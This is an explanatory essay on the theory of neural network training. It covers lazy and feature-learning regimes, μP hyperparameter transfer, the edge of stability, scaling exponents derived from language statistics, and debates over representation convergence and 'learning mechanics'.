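The same network can train in either way. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden units' weights grew and gathered around the directions the three-unit network uses. When they multiplied the output by 30, those weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

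Lazy training can need far more data. Suppose the target is the product of three of 1,000 inputs, each +1 or −1. There are about 166 million such products, all uncorrelated with one another. After a million examples, a kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of a million fixed functions, one per example. Those functions can capture at most 0.6% of the average product, by the version of Pythagoras's theorem used for hidden parity. For a fully connected network, the infinite-width kernel treats all inputs alike, so no product is easier to learn than another.

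Feature learning helps most with staircase targets such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where the number of examples a network needs grows only linearly with the number of inputs. A kernel method with a million examples would still miss nearly all of the last term.

The kernel theory exactly describes a kind of training that leaves out much of what makes networks useful. It may describe some later stages of training better, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear.

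### Tuning a large model on a small one

Analysing wide networks has also solved a practical problem. Before training, developers have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate. Trying many values on the largest model is too expensive, and the best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one.

Adam, a common variant of SGD, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of how steep the slope is. A hidden unit with n inputs of size 1 can therefore change by up to n times the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.001, this maximum is about 0.26 for 256 inputs but 8.2 for 8,192. Dividing the learning rate by 32 in the wider network reduces the maximum to 0.26 again.

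The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends this reasoning to every layer. It sets how starting weights and learning rates should depend on width, so that training changes the hidden values by a similar amount at any width. Greg Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers can then tune a small model and use the same basic settings for a large one. They transferred settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion, and the larger model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

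Here, theory predicts the settings for a model before anyone has trained it. But the proof is about models of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the best settings change so little between models of practical width.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate also affects which part of parameter space training reaches. If the loss is ½λx², one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. The size of x shrinks when λ is below 2/η, which is 20 when η = 0.1. At that learning rate, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so x shrinks, while a curvature of 25 gives −1.5, so x alternates in sign and grows.

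In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the data at every step, and measured the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. The curvature rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there or slightly above, while the loss kept falling over the long run. Halving the learning rate doubled that level.

The two-parameter loss ½yx² shows what can stop the swings from growing forever. Its curvature in the x direction is y. If y is slightly above 20, x swings more and more widely. But each step also lowers y by 0.05x², which is 0.0005 when x is 0.1 and 0.2 when x is 2. Wider swings therefore lower y faster, until it falls below 20 and the swings shrink.

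Alex Damian and colleagues worked out a general version of this mechanism in 2022. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues showed that training with all the data at every step, averaged over the swings, closely follows a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature. Theorists derived why the curvature stops at 2/η only after experiments had shown that it does. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks, and the theory doesn't yet fully cover SGD or Adam.

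Developers can't choose a safe learning rate just by measuring the initial curvature, because training changes it. It is less clear whether low curvature improves generalisation. In the forum post *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher in the field suspects that low curvature is a proxy for some more basic property. Rescaling ReLU weights can change the curvature without changing the function the network computes, which supports this suspicion.

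### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues expect results like these to grow into "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training modelled on physics. It would predict averages such as the loss, not the value of each weight. They give five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become easier to analyse as their width or depth grows without limit.
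- Simple laws describe large-scale quantities. For example, late in training, an image classifier's last hidden layer represents all images of one class almost identically and spaces the classes evenly.
- Theorists can separate the effects of different hyperparameters.
- Networks with different architectures or training data often behave alike and develop similar representations.

They also answer common objections:

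| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Decades of work have produced no theory | Deep learning's success is recent, and researchers can now test ideas quickly on real networks |
| Solvable networks are far simpler than language models | Partial theories can already help with large models |
| A model's behaviour matters more than its equations | Both need study, just as physics and psychology do |
| The field needs a theory of data instead | It needs both |
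| AI will find the theory first | People will probably contribute for some time, and they need to understand the theory to oversee AI |

The first reply shows that past failure isn't conclusive, but it doesn't show that success is likely.

Simon and colleagues concede that large gaps remain. Researchers have no general way to predict scaling exponents in advance, and no agreed measure of the simplicity that training favours. They look for "features" inside networks but have no formal definition of a feature. They can't explain why Adam trains language models better than plain SGD. The most serious gap may be the lack of a theory of natural data, since both the exponents and the right measure of simplicity probably depend on the data.

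### Predicting a scaling exponent

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have made progress on the exponent for data. They use two properties of text:

- The next token is easier to predict with more context. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).
- Tokens that are further apart are less correlated. At a distance of n tokens, the strongest correlation is proportional to n^(−β).

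With P training tokens, sampling noise hides correlations smaller than about 1/√P. A model can therefore use context only up to the distance n at which n^(−β) = 1/√P, or n = P^(1/(2β)). Substituting this n into the formula for uncertainty gives an avoidable loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short AI-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much data should let a model use 3.7 times as much context and reduce the avoidable loss by 35%. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions matched the learning curves of small transformers within the margin of error over most of the range tested.

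This is close to a derivation, but not yet a forecast from text alone, because most long contexts are too rare to count. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of models they had already trained. They also assume that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, which they expect to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. The useful context in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens long, while current models can read more than 100,000.

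### Do different models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. One test gives pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. If six of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption in the language model, that pair scores 60%. With 1,000 pairs, unrelated models would average about 1%.

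Other measures compare all the similarities at once, and chance can raise their scores much more. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated models score higher when their representations contain more numbers. When n items are each represented by d numbers of random noise, one popular measure gives a score of roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 for d = 100 and 0.5 for d = 1,000. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by chance.

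To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items and measured how high each score could get by chance alone. After this correction, the convergence in the overall measures largely disappeared. Models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that the overall measures depend on distances and the neighbour measure doesn't, so the comparison mixed up two differences. The paper instead used an overall measure that ignores distances when comparing models. It found the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each model, then checked whether two models linked the same pairs. Agreement still generally grew with model size, but it weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too. Models seem to converge more on which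 things are related than on how closely they are related.

The conclusion still depends heavily on the choice of measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to treating convergence as evidence of a single underlying reality. Similar training data could explain much of the convergence, since people took the pictures and wrote the captions about the same things. Convergence would still help theorists, because a result about one network would be more likely to hold for others.

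### The sceptics' reply

The forum post *Quick Paper Review* responds to Simon and colleagues. It finds a stronger case for their claim that some theory will emerge than for their claim that it will be useful or broad, but finds neither case convincing. It argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained results that were already known, with μP as the main exception. Even there, it adds, researchers could have found such rules by experiment or with simple models. It also points out that researchers in learning mechanics don't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned.

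The first criticism fits the edge of stability, which experimenters found before theorists explained it. It fits Cagnetta and colleagues' work less well, since they calculated the exponents without fitting them to the learning curves they wanted to predict. Diaz-Rodriguez makes the related complaint that theorems about idealised networks rarely lead to predictions an experiment could refute. He wants theorists to specify what we should observe in a real network if their idea is right, as Lee and colleagues could do with the kernel theory.

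A commenter on the review argued that the theory of training is impressive, and that its failure to explain leading models suggests the important structure is in the data. The reviewer replied that generalisation also depends on the learner, and asked why an adequate explanation must exist.

### What the gap means for general intelligence

The lack of a complete theory of deep learning is poor evidence about whether it can reach general intelligence. Nobody would expect such a theory by now either way, because the networks would be just as hard to analyse. Human brains, for example, are generally intelligent, and nobody can fully explain how they work.

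The gap does make extrapolation riskier. Under Boyle's law, a gas's pressure multiplied by its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. The law works well for air at ordinary pressures but fails at very high ones, partly because the molecules take up space. This failure is hard to predict from measurements at ordinary pressures, but a theory of molecules explains it. No comparable theory shows where scaling laws might fail. This uncertainty applies equally to predictions that the trends will lead to general intelligence and to predictions that they will stop short of it.

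A better theory could also reveal a limit that nobody has noticed. Engineers built steam engines long before thermodynamics showed that an engine working between 100°C and 20°C can turn at most 21% of its heat into work. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the statistics of text may similarly limit how fast language models can improve with more data. But they add that other architectures or training methods might improve faster, as some networks do on artificial data.

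Even a complete theory of the loss might not fully explain deep learning's success, because a model's average loss doesn't determine what it can do. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, but none is about which abilities a model will gain from training.
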